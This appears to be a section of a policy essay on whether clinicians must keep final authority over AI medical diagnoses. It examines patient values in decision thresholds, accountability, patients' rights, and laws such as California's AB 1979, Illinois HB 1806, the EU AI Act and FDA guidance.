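Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, apply the same reasoning to prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause a dangerous infection. Suppose two men each have an 8% risk of a serious prostate cancer. The first thinks the benefit of finding a cancer is 9 times the harm of a needless biopsy. His threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so he declines the biopsy. The second has young children and puts the benefit at 19 times the harm. His threshold is 5%, so he accepts.

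Suppose two men each have an 8% risk of cancer. The first would accept up to 9 needless biopsies to find one cancer, and the second would accept up to 19. Among 100 men with this risk, biopsies would find 8 cancers and needlessly hurt 92 men. If each needless biopsy counts as one unit of harm, finding the 8 cancers is worth 72 units to the first man and 152 to the second, so it is sensible for the first to decline a biopsy and for the second to have one. A more accurate estimate of the risk would lead them to the same choice only if it was below 5% or above 10%.

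Vickers and colleagues add that a threshold as low as 2% or 3% might be plausible for skin cancer, because a skin biopsy is much safer. Most people with a suspicious mole and an 8% risk of cancer would therefore probably make the same choice, which is another reason not to generalise from moles.

Patients can also disagree about treatment when the diagnosis is certain. Djulbegovic and colleagues extend the model to patients who have had a blood clot and are deciding whether to keep taking a drug that prevents another. The drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot without it is above *vh*/*r*, where *h* is the chance that the drug causes serious bleeding, *r* is the share of clots it prevents, and *v* is how bad the patient thinks a bleed is compared with a clot.

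Suppose the drug prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. Someone who thinks a bleed and a clot are equally bad should take it if their risk of another clot is above 2.5%. For someone who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 5%. If the risk is 4%, the first person should take the drug and the second shouldn't. The 75-year-old in the example from Pozzi and colleagues, who has a history of bleeding and is afraid of it, may well weigh bleeds and clots as the second person does.

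This is a strong argument against letting a diagnostic system decide the treatment, however accurate it is. But because the values in the formula are the patient's, the argument supports giving the final say to the patient much better than it supports giving it to the doctor.

### Whose values the software uses

A system that recommends treatments has to rank them, and the ranking may depend on values that the patient doesn't share. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sorted treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended), and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. A patient who would rather have one comfortable year than two miserable ones might rank them differently. McDougall fears that if such value judgements are fixed and hidden, medicine could move back towards paternalism,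 with a computer's ranking taking the place of the doctor's judgement.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replies in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that this argument confuses evidence-based advice with decision-making. A patient could indeed turn down Watson's advice, but if her preferred treatment was in the red section, she had to argue for it against an apparently scientific verdict. McDougall thinks the patient's values should shape the ranking from the start. Di Nucci's reply also doesn't cover autonomous systems. If a program discharges everyone whose risk is below 10%, the man with a threshold of 5% never hears that he could have had a biopsy.

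A better reply is that software can ask patients what they value. McDougall herself proposes "value-flexible" systems that would do this, and she thinks they could help doctors and patients share decisions. For the biopsy, the software could ask a patient how many men like him he would biopsy to find one cancer. An answer of 10 gives a risk threshold of 10%, and an answer of 20 gives 5%. Researchers have also developed more formal ways to elicit preferences. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* describes one, again using prostate biopsy as its example.

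Doctors don't always ask patients what risk would justify a biopsy, either. Vickers and colleagues describe this threshold as the doctor's preference for a given patient, often influenced by a discussion with the patient, and they consider it unreasonable for anyone to require a risk above 20% before accepting a prostate biopsy. But *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram*, which tests a newer prostate model, evaluates thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%, and warns against treating any of them as a universal cut-off.

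Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% in that study avoided 21 more biopsies but missed 6 more significant cancers. The other 15 biopsies would have been needless, so the higher threshold is better only for someone who thinks a missed cancer is less than 2.5 times as bad as a needless biopsy. Some elderly or very ill men might think so, but a doctor who applied 30% to everyone would be imposing a value judgement, just as Watson did.

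A doctor may understand a patient's values better than a questionnaire can. A patient might tell the software that he doesn't mind side effects, while his doctor remembers that he gave up his last tablets because they made him drowsy. This is a good reason for the doctor to take part in the conversation, but it is also a claim about accuracy, in this case about what the patient wants. A hospital could test it, for instance by asking patients a year later whether they regretted decisions they had made with a doctor, with software or with both.

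### Answering for the decision

When a decision harms a patient, somebody should explain what happened, apologise, try to put it right and accept blame if they deserve it. Software can't accept blame, and an apology from it would mean little. Some people conclude that a clinician must make the decision.

But people can be held responsible for individual decisions they didn't make. If a hospital laboratory mixes up two blood samples, the hospital is responsible even though no manager saw the samples. Similarly, a hospital could name a person who is responsible for choosing a diagnostic program, testing it and continuing to use it. The developer could be responsible for faults in the design. Patients would then have someone to hold to account, even if no doctor had approved their diagnosis.

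Requiring a doctor's approval may also put the blame on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) gives that name to human operators who take the blame for systems they had little control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, but these operators protect the technology's reputation instead of the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so water drained out of the reactor. The operators had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generators and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

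Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they did because the control room gave them incorrect information. The managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble and had chosen not to shut the reactor down, but most of the blame fell on the people in the control room.

Elish's main cases come from nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars, so applying them to medicine takes some care. But the dermatologist in the earlier mole example seems to be in a similar position. If she approves every output, she signs off on the system's ten errors in 100, including eight that she would have avoided on her own. A patient could reasonably ask why she didn't act on her own judgment.

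She would then also have overruled the system on the 18 moles where only it was right. Blaming her for the eight would be unfair unless something distinguished them from the 18 at the time. Negligence law may treat her differently, but that doesn't affect the moral point.

Fear of blame could also make her decisions worse. She might choose the verdict that is easier to defend, or remove every disputed mole because nobody is likely to sue her over a small scar. Patients would then have unnecessary operations so that she could avoid blame.

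Blaming a clinician for a wrong diagnosis is fairer if she has the means to catch the system's errors and her employer won't punish her for overruling it. But if she still makes more errors than the system, giving her the final say leads to worse diagnoses, even though patients can more fairly blame her for them. Most patients would probably prefer fewer errors, as long as someone was accountable for those that remained.

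The accountability argument for requiring a doctor's approval is stronger when nobody else will take responsibility for the system. Suppose the developer's contract disclaims all responsibility, and the hospital tells injured patients to complain to the developer. The doctor's approval may then be the only accountability patients have, which could justify some loss of accuracy. It would be better to hold the hospital and the developer responsible, since they, unlike the doctor, can change the system.

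### Refusing AI

Patients might have rights, such as the right to refuse AI, that hold even when AI is more accurate than their doctors. *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis* (Ploug and Holm, 2023) describes the right to a diagnosis made entirely by physicians as mainly political. It allows people to act on their concerns about AI's role in society, as long as those concerns are rational and fit for public debate.

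*Should we have a right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning* (2020), a reply to earlier work on the subject, accepts that patients have a right to refuse AI but denies that it depends on their rational interests. If it did, somebody would have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. This objection seems right, because a competent adult can refuse a blood transfusion for reasons that her doctors find absurd, and it would be odd to demand better reasons for refusing a computer program.

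However, a right to a human diagnosis requires more of a hospital than a right to be left alone, because the hospital has to supply a doctor who can make the diagnosis unaided. If doctors lose practice as they use AI, fewer will be able to do this, and those who can may be less accurate. The patient also takes on a higher risk (20% rather than 10% in the mole case). She may accept that risk for herself, but her reasons don't justify imposing it on patients who would rather have the AI.

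### A second opinion

Ploug and Holm think that refusal is a poor form of protection anyway. A patient who refuses AI avoids its mistakes but also loses its benefits, and does nothing to correct its errors. As AI improves, fewer people will want to give up those benefits. They therefore prefer a right to a second opinion, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm.
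2. AI will inevitably harm some patients through inaccurate or biased diagnoses.
3. A second opinion protects patients against some of this harm, and does so better than a right to consent or to refuse.
4. There is no compelling reason against a right to a second opinion.
5. So patients should have this right when AI is involved in their diagnosis.

Doctors also make inaccurate and biased diagnoses, but Ploug and Holm apply the right only to AI because a patient can ask a doctor for her reasons and ask her to think again. A system that is no longer learning will give the same output every time it receives the same data. They also expect automation bias and loss of skill to make doctors less able to catch the system's errors.

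These are real differences, but a doctor who reconsiders may simply defend her first opinion, and a patient whose doctor is biased against him needs a second opinion just as much. The argument seems to support a general right, with some extra reasons when AI is involved.

Ploug and Holm think another AI system could provide the second opinion instead of a doctor, as long as the two systems are substantially independent. Suppose each system diagnoses 90 out of 100 moles correctly. If their errors are independent, their diagnoses will differ on 18 moles, including nine of the first system's ten errors. When their diagnoses match, they will be right about 99% of the time. If both systems get the same six moles wrong, perhaps because they were trained on the same photographs, their diagnoses will differ on only eight moles, including only four of the first system's errors.

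When two equally accurate systems disagree, the patient learns that the diagnosis is doubtful but not which system is right. He still needs a biopsy or some other evidence. A doctor could help him get it, but the right to a second opinion doesn't require giving her the power to overrule either system.

### Choosing AI without a doctor

If respect for patients' choices supports a right to refuse AI, it might also support a right to choose AI without a doctor. Ploug and Holm argue that it does, at least when a fully automated decision is likely to lead to a better outcome than one involving a human. In their view, patients should have this right in addition to their right under European data-protection law not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing.

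Most proposals contain only protective rights. Holm (2024), in slides for a talk in Basel, lists rights to know that AI was involved, to contest its output, to get a second opinion and to receive "human only" care. *Towards an EU Charter of Digital Patients' Rights* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) proposes new rights, including a right not to be subject to automated medical decision-making and a right to meaningful human contact.

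In a 2025 proposal, Ploug, Holm and three colleagues call for patients to be able to request an explanation, give or withdraw consent, and seek a second opinion, according to the Royal Society of Medicine's announcement, *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare*. Patients could also refuse diagnosis or screening that uses publicly available data without their consent. Ploug says in the announcement that patients differ in their values about accuracy and the role of AI in their care. That is a good reason for rights of refusal, but some patients will value accuracy most and want as little human involvement as possible.

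We can reasonably treat the two choices differently, because patients can generally refuse any treatment but can't demand whatever treatment they like. A doctor doesn't have to prescribe antibiotics for a cold, for example. So respect for choice doesn't by itself oblige a hospital to offer AI without a doctor. To establish that obligation, Ploug and Holm also need their premise that health services should provide the best care they can.

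Respect for patients' choices is a stronger argument against a law requiring a human decision-maker than for one. Suppose a clinic wants to offer a well-tested AI system, and a patient who has seen its record wants to use it without paying for a dermatologist. A law that gives a dermatologist the final say overrides both. Respect for the patient's choice can't justify that law, although other reasons might.

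One possible justification for requiring a human decision-maker is that many patients can't judge the evidence about AI systems. Regulators could solve much of this problem by approving only systems that perform well, as they do with drugs. Another worry is that poor patients would get software while rich patients got doctors. Someone who has to choose between a program today and a dermatologist in nine months isn't choosing very freely. But taking away the program would leave that patient with a nine-month wait, so the better remedy is to provide more dermatologists or make the program good enough that rich patients want it too.

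### Professional independence

Doctors' organisations often defend the clinician's role by appealing to professional independence, the freedom to make clinical judgements without pressure from employers, insurers, companies or governments. The American Medical Association calls AI "augmented intelligence", and *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2023) explains that the term emphasises that these systems must assist clinicians, not replace them. An association of physicians has an obvious interest in that policy. The policy may still be right, but patients should ask how it benefits them.

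Patients gain a lot from an independent doctor if the software serves somebody else's interests. Suppose a hospital wants to spend less on biopsies, so it sets its program to recommend one only when the risk is at least 10%. The program then advises against a biopsy for a man whose risk is 8%, even though he would want one at 5%. A doctor who can see the 8%, and whose employer can't punish her for overriding the program, can tell him that a biopsy would suit his values. Hatherley lists the growing influence of private technology companies over medical decisions among the risks of medical AI, and an independent doctor is one protection against it.

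A patient benefits when his doctor is independent of the hospital's accountants, but he gains much less if she uses that independence to replace the program's 8% risk estimate with a less accurate one of her own. A rule could protect doctors' independence from the accountants without also protecting independence from good evidence. It could let doctors depart from a program's recommendation on a patient's behalf while leaving the program's risk estimate in the record.

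Independent doctors can have financial interests too. A urologist paid per biopsy has a reason to prefer a low threshold. Patients would be safer if the software had to display both the risk and the threshold, so that neither the hospital nor the doctor could hide a value judgement in a recommendation.

### Whether care needs control of the diagnosis

The last reason is that sick people need care as well as correct answers. In *The Duty to Care*, a forthcoming article described by Bar-Ilan University, Tamar Tavory and her co-author argue that existing AI regulation tends to treat the patient as an independent holder of rights. But patients are often anxious, confused or overwhelmed, and must rely on someone else's judgement. A right to contest a diagnosis isn't much use to a patient who is too frightened to understand it. Tavory and her co-author also think that keeping a "human in the loop"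 isn't enough by itself.

Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) ask in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* what care looks like when a clinician deals with data as much as people. One possible answer is that caring for a patient means taking responsibility for what happens to him, which a doctor does not do if she only passes on a verdict she can't change.

Ordinary medicine gives a reason to doubt that a doctor must be able to overrule a diagnosis in order to care for a patient. A doctor who sends a patient's tissue to a pathologist normally accepts the report, and nobody thinks she cares less about the patient because someone else made the diagnosis. Hatherley quotes an account that divides the care in a clinical relationship into two parts. Emotional care includes trust, empathy, respect and warmth, while cognitive care includes gathering and sharing information, educating the patient and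 managing expectations. A doctor could provide both without being able to overrule a diagnosis.

Ploug and Holm call explaining a diagnosis a moral act, because the doctor has to judge how much patients can understand, what they need to know to make a decision and what makes them vulnerable. They expect AI to diagnose better than doctors in some fields long before it can make these judgments. If they are right, patients in those fields will still need clinicians to explain the diagnoses that AI makes.

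Dr Smith does need some power to look after Brendan properly. She should be able to have a test repeated, ask for a second opinion, delay an operation he isn't ready for and help him refuse one he doesn't want. If she thinks the system is wrong, she should be free to tell him so, and to tell him how often the system is right when she and it disagree. These powers let her act for his sake and leave the decision about his treatment with him.

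AI might also give doctors more time to talk with their patients. The cardiologist Eric Topol thinks its greatest benefit could be restoring the human connection between doctors and patients, partly by freeing doctors from other work. Hatherley argues that medical AI is more likely to damage trust, empathy and communication. Much depends on what hospitals do with the time saved. If a program saves a dermatologist ten minutes per patient, her hospital could let her spend them talking to the patient or book another appointment. A rule requiring her to repeat the program's diagnosis herself would use up those ten minutes.

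## Laws that reserve the decision to a clinician

Some laws require a person, usually a licensed clinician, to have a say when AI helps decide a patient's care. Such a law may protect accuracy, patients' trust, accountability or a profession's role, and its supporters often mention several of these. If good trials showed that AI did better alone, a law that protects only accuracy should let the AI decide. If the law would still require a clinician, either it protects something else or nobody planned for that result.

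California has one of the newest of these laws, Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Assemblymember Mia Bonta wrote the bill, and the California Nurses Association, a trade union, sponsored it.

### What AB 1979 requires

The act requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever a decision-support system informs a patient's care (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979*, 2026). The definition covers any AI that produces a prediction, classification or recommendation to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, which clearly includes a program that labels moles.

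The act also prohibits these organisations from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. They also can't use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing such a function, so a clinic can't replace a nurse with an untrained assistant who follows a program's instructions.

Diagnosis is one of the reserved functions. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the July version explains that, under existing law, only a licensed human being may practise medicine in California, and AI may not diagnose or treat patients. A Californian clinic would therefore probably break the law if it let DERM discharge patients with harmless moles, as English clinics may. The act has no exception for systems that regulators have cleared or that trials have shown to be better than doctors. This leaves some doubt even about IDx-DR, the federally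 approved eye-screening device, whose position may depend on whether a screening result counts as a diagnosis.

However, the ban depends on other laws. If legislators decided that reading certain images no longer required a licence, the ban would stop covering that task without any change to AB 1979. Legislators could therefore act on evidence that AI does better alone, but a hospital couldn't do so without a change in the law.

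The act mostly exempts administrative work. It doesn't cover automated documentation and messages that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders or notices that a patient's record has changed. Its definition of decision support excludes booking, payment and patient-education materials if the work doesn't require a licence. Trainees working towards a licence may use AI tools in a supervised course.

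Enforcement is rather limited. A physician who violates the act answers to the Medical Board or its counterpart for osteopathic doctors. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant licensing board can seek an injunction or restraining order. The section that imposes the act's duties on organisations sets no fine. A prosecutor might still use the state's general unfair-competition law. That law covers any unlawful business practice, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026).

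Under the act, companies that offer health chatbots directly to the public must keep users' medical information confidential. The act treats them as health care providers only for that purpose, according to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026). The rule about professional judgement therefore applies to a clinic that uses a well-tested system, but not to a patient who asks a chatbot about the same mole at home.

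### How the bill changed

The original, much stricter version of the bill in March 2026 would have banned AI "for any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" by a licensed professional, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). Taken literally, this would have stopped a radiologist from using a program to highlight suspicious areas on a mammogram, because reading a mammogram requires judgment.

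By April the bill banned only AI that would "replace" professional judgement. A coalition of doctors' groups, hospitals and health plans objected that this wording was still vague enough to amount to a ban on AI in health care. The privacy committee then proposed replacing it with two requirements. No clinical decision could rest solely on a decision-support system's output, and a professional had to exercise independent judgement when reviewing and approving any decision based on that output. "Clinical decision" included assessing patients, educating them and handing them over to another professional. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the April version, each violation could have cost up to $2,500 as unfair competition.

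Legislators later weakened both requirements. The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) show that they first replaced the duty to exercise judgement with a duty to retain the ability to exercise it. They then deleted the rule against decisions based solely on AI output, and turned the duty to "ensure" into a duty to take reasonable steps. But the July version contained the ban on AI performing licensed functions independently, which was not in the April version.

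Suppose a dermatologist approves every result from a program that assesses moles without looking at the moles herself. Under the April version, her clinic would have broken both requirements, because the decisions rested solely on the output and she exercised no judgement. Under the enacted law, the clinic has probably complied if she had the time and freedom to disagree. The clinic would break the law if a manager told her to approve everything, because she could no longer judge for herself. The outcome is less clear if the clinic gives her ten seconds per mole, since she could disagree in theory and no court has yet decided what steps are reasonable.

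Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the act under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call" and describes a duty to ensure that a provider exercises independent judgement. That description fits the April version better than the law Newsom signed.

Even senators who supported the bill described it in different ways. At the June hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026), Jerry McNerney backed it because he wanted a human in the loop. The committee's chair, Christopher Cabaldon, liked that it didn't require a human to make every decision. He thought it was meant to stop anyone from overriding a professional's judgement when the decision was hers. The enacted law is closer to McNerney's description for diagnosis and treatment, which only licensed people may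 perform, and closer to Cabaldon's for work that needs no licence.

### What nurses, hospitals and physicians wanted

The nurses' union gave several kinds of reasons for the bill. Dolores Trujillo, a nurse, told the hearing that when she hands over a patient at the end of a shift, she decides what the next nurse most needs to know, including her own worries about the patient. She doubted that an algorithm could make that judgement. This is a claim about accuracy, and a hospital could test it by comparing what nurses and software leave out of handovers.

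The union's argument about accountability doesn't depend on accuracy. AI systems hold no licence, owe patients no duties, and can't face discipline from a licensing board. In National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, the union's president, Sandy Reding, also said that patients trust nurses and the governor should too. The same press release quotes a labour leader who supported a companion bill partly because it would keep AI from replacing "our jobs". Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim for a union, but it gives patients no reason to prefer a nurse's decision.

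In support of the bill, Bonta cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly without AI, 76% to 78% with a carefully designed model, and 62% with a biased one, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). She concluded that having a human in the loop is not a panacea. She is right, but this is an odd argument for a law that protects the human's judgement, since the clinicians were free to reject the biased model's advice and often failed to. The result is a better argument for testing models before anyone uses them.

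A companion law, SB 503, does more to address that problem. It requires developers to give hospitals information about a system's training data, performance and bias, and requires hospitals to monitor the system's effects. Those duties would be useful even if AI performed better without a clinician, because they help hospitals find out whether it does.

Mark Farouk of the California Hospital Association accepted the bill's main principle, telling senators that a licensed professional, not software, must hold final authority over patient care. But he objected to requiring hospitals, under threat of penalties, to ensure that professionals used their judgement, and he worried about the effect on medical training. In the association's letter later that month, *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), he complained that the bill failed to distinguish AI that informs decisions from AI that replaces them. The association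 eventually became neutral, according to its bill tracker, *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)*.

The California Medical Association, which represents physicians, also opposed the early versions. It argued that they would prohibit useful tools even under a physician's direct supervision, and that a blanket ban would not produce the best outcomes for patients. In June it still opposed the bill unless it was amended, but by August it was no longer on the Medical Board's list of opponents. Radiologists and a group representing physician practices were still listed. The board, which was neutral on the bill, warned that its list might be out of date.

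These opponents cited accuracy to defend AI as a tool, but they did not argue that AI should ever decide alone. The legislature therefore heard a lot about how much a law should restrict doctors who use AI, but little about what should happen if doctors make the AI's diagnoses worse.

If that happened, AB 1979's requirements would not change. Even if a dermatologist's overrulings lowered accuracy from 90% to 85%, as in the earlier mole example, the clinic would still have to let her overrule the system. It could show her the figures, and she could choose to follow the system every time, but the clinic could not make her do so. Accountability and the profession's role can explain this rule, but accuracy can't, at least in a clinic where the figures are known.

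### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois went further in August 2025 with HB 1806, which deals only with therapy. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, such as keeping records. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect clients' emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Nobody may offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

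HB 1806 is meant partly to protect people from bad advice, such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal person. But it has no exception for programs that prove safe and effective, so it would ban even an AI therapist that relieved depression better than human therapists did.

Therapy is probably the best case for such a rule, because a client's relationship with a therapist may be part of what helps, whereas a mole is cancerous or harmless whoever examines it. If the relationship helps, researchers should be able to detect the benefit in trials. If an AI program still did better in those trials, defenders of the ban would have to argue that the relationship is worth having even if the client recovers less well. Some clients would agree, but others would rather recover sooner, particularly if the alternative is a long wait for a therapist.

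California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 903, but it would have let AI communicate therapeutically with patients if the FDA had cleared it to do so. Under that exception, who may provide therapy could have changed with the evidence. Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought its definitions were broad enough to harm legitimate clinical tools.

### Oversight and refusal in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

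The stated aim of Article 14 is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't mention the doctor-patient relationship or require the overseer to be a doctor. It also doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, because the oversight should suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. A program that discharged patients with harmless moles could plausibly comply if a trained person monitored its results and could stop it.

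Even if AI did better alone, Article 14 would still require someone to have the power to override it. But a hospital could use that power sparingly, for example when the program began to miss cancers in younger women. This would reduce accuracy much less than having a less accurate doctor review every case.

Developers don't have to comply yet, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027 for high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The original 2024 Act put medical devices in the second group if an outside body has to assess them before sale.

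Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to send a patient home with a suspected melanoma would surely qualify. There are exceptions, but a solely automated decision that uses health data generally needs either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

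Article 22 gives this right to the patient. A patient who has seen the evidence and prefers the more accurate system can consent to a decision without a doctor, whereas AB 1979 gives Californian patients no way to waive the clinician's role. Article 22 therefore protects people's control over how decisions about them are made, and it lets them act on evidence that AI does better alone. A patient who consents keeps the right to request human intervention and to contest the decision.

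Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a doctor's approval always took a decision outside the rule, a hospital could avoid it by having her click a button. European data-protection authorities have said that token human involvement isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German credit agency's score could itself be an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The same might be true of a hospital's risk score if doctors nearly always follow it, though a court could treat a doctor who has good evidence that the score is accurate differently from a lender who simply defers to it.

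### The FDA's test

A federal statute excludes some software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional and let her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she isn't meant to rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance on decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends giving her a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its logic, and the data behind it.

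Software that analyses medical images is classed as a device, even if the doctor can see the basis for its results. This includes a program that assesses moles from photographs. A program that calculates a risk score from a patient's records is also a device if the doctor can't see what the score is based on.

A developer can still sell software that fails the test, but must follow the rules for devices, which for riskier products include FDA review. If a system did better alone, its developer could apply to sell it as an autonomous device, as the maker of IDx-DR did. The professional therefore checks the software if she can see the reasons for its recommendations, and the regulator checks it if she can't. This rule is about safety and accuracy, and it doesn't protect the doctor's role for its own sake.

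Its weakness is that it assumes a doctor who can review a recommendation will do so, and do it well. Experiments on explanations give mixed support for that. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA will also now generally tolerate software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. That seems sensible, since adding inappropriate options would help nobody, but a doctor who sees only one answer may be less likely to think of another.

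States decide who may practise medicine, even when a system has federal clearance. The FDA could therefore accept that a system works safely without a clinician, and a Californian clinic might still be unable to use it that way. The World Medical Association's Porto statement, which is not law, is more permissive than California because it accepts independent AI for well-defined tasks under human accountability. Confirming that a mole is harmless could be one of those tasks. The statement therefore allows for better evidence to justify independent use, but it doesn't specify how much evidence a task would need.

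### A signature without judgement

A common objection to these laws is that they ensure a clinician signs off on a decision, but not that she uses her own judgement. The sponsors of AB 1979 raised it themselves. The nurses' union criticised the "false promise" of a human in the loop, in which AI makes the real decision and a clinician only supervises or signs off. It wanted a "human in command" instead. But the enacted law only protects a clinician's ability to take command, and she may be too busy or too trusting to use it.

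Writing a much better law would be difficult. A hospital can count approvals, but the count won't show whether a dermatologist examined each mole before agreeing with the system or never looked. Opponents of the April version said it would force them to create new audits and paperwork to demonstrate independent judgement. They had a point, because clinicians can tick a box marked "I have exercised my judgement" whether or not they have.

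A hospital could learn more by occasionally planting wrong outputs, with safeguards to keep them from reaching patients. Suppose a dermatologist catches four in ten of the planted errors but also rejects one in ten of the system's correct verdicts. She is plainly exercising judgement, but if the system is right about 90 moles in 100, she corrects 4 errors and creates 9, so accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. Making clinicians think harder about each case would answer the objection about signatures, but it might not help patients.

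Defenders can reply that the signature is also meant to keep a licensed person responsible and give the patient recourse. A board can investigate a doctor, question her and take away her licence, but it can't do any of this to software. This is an advantage when the doctor had a fair chance to prevent the harm. Otherwise, the signature leaves her to take the blame for a system she barely controlled, as Elish describes.

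California's legislature tried to deal with this in a companion bill, AB 2575, which would have prohibited employers from punishing health workers for overriding or relying on a decision-support system. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would also have stopped developers and hospitals from using a clinician's failure to override an output as a defence against their own liability. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that its "solely based on" standard of proof was impractical and that the labour commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care.

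Both objections may be fair, but the veto leaves nurses only partly protected. AB 1979 protects a nurse's ability to disagree with the software, so a hospital that punished her for disagreeing would arguably violate it. But she gets no complaint procedure of her own, and a developer can still try to shift the blame to her. A law that keeps clinicians responsible should also protect them when they act on that responsibility.

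The reply about appeals suits European law better than Californian law, because AB 1979 gives patients no right to ask for a review. California's Medical Practice Act also doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they use AI, and patients can hardly appeal against a diagnosis made by software if they don't know that software made it. Another state law does require some AI-written messages to include a notice and instructions for reaching a human.

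An appeal also doesn't require a clinician to approve every case beforehand. A clinic could let a system clear moles it judged harmless, tell patients that the system had made the decision, and have a dermatologist examine anyone who objected. If 5 patients in 100 objected, she could spend 20 times as long on each as she could if she checked all 100. But a patient whose melanoma the system had labelled harmless would probably go home relieved, so the clinic would also need to check a random sample of the other 95.

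## Rules under which authority follows evidence

Some rules let an AI system act without a clinician's approval once it has performed well enough. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how much evidence is enough, who judges it, and what happens if the system later gets worse.

### The retinal test of 2018

IDx-DR, a retinal-screening device, was the first diagnostic AI that US regulators allowed to work alone. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it only to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes, and it doesn't choose a treatment. A positive result sends the patient to an eye specialist, and a negative one means another test in a year.

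Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe the evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary-care sites, and 819 had fully analysable results. A separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, so the device was compared with an independent assessment rather than a local doctor's opinion.

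The trial's pass marks, fixed in advance, were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The device scored 87.2% and 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the pass mark.

The device did not have to beat an eye specialist. The relevant comparison for a screening test is with what would otherwise happen to the patients, many of whom would not be examined at all. Suppose a specialist would find 95 cases in 100, but only half of the patients ever see one. Specialists would then find about 48 of the 100 cases. With a sensitivity of 87%, the device misses about one case in eight, but it would still find about 87 of the 100 if it tested everybody at their ordinary appointment.

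A later trial gives this argument some support. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI eye test at their clinic or to the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of the others. The participants were younger than the adults the FDA had in mind, and the trial did not measure whether the examinations saved sight.

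The rule is weakest on what happens if performance falls. The manufacturer has to report serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and the FDA can act on them, but a clinic doesn't automatically lose the right to use the device alone if sensitivity there drops to 75%. The clinic may not even find out about the drop, because a patient with a false negative result feels fine, and if her sight fails years later, her doctor may never connect it with the test.

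### Utah's pilot

Utah has instead tried letting a system gain independence in stages while it treats patients. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. In January 2026 the state announced that the company Doctronic could use AI to renew prescriptions.

When a prescription comes up for renewal, a doctor has already identified the illness and chosen the drug, and the program decides only whether the patient can have another 30, 60 or 90 days of it. Because this isn't diagnosis, the pilot can't show whether AI should diagnose alone, but it does show how a government might hand over a medical decision in steps.

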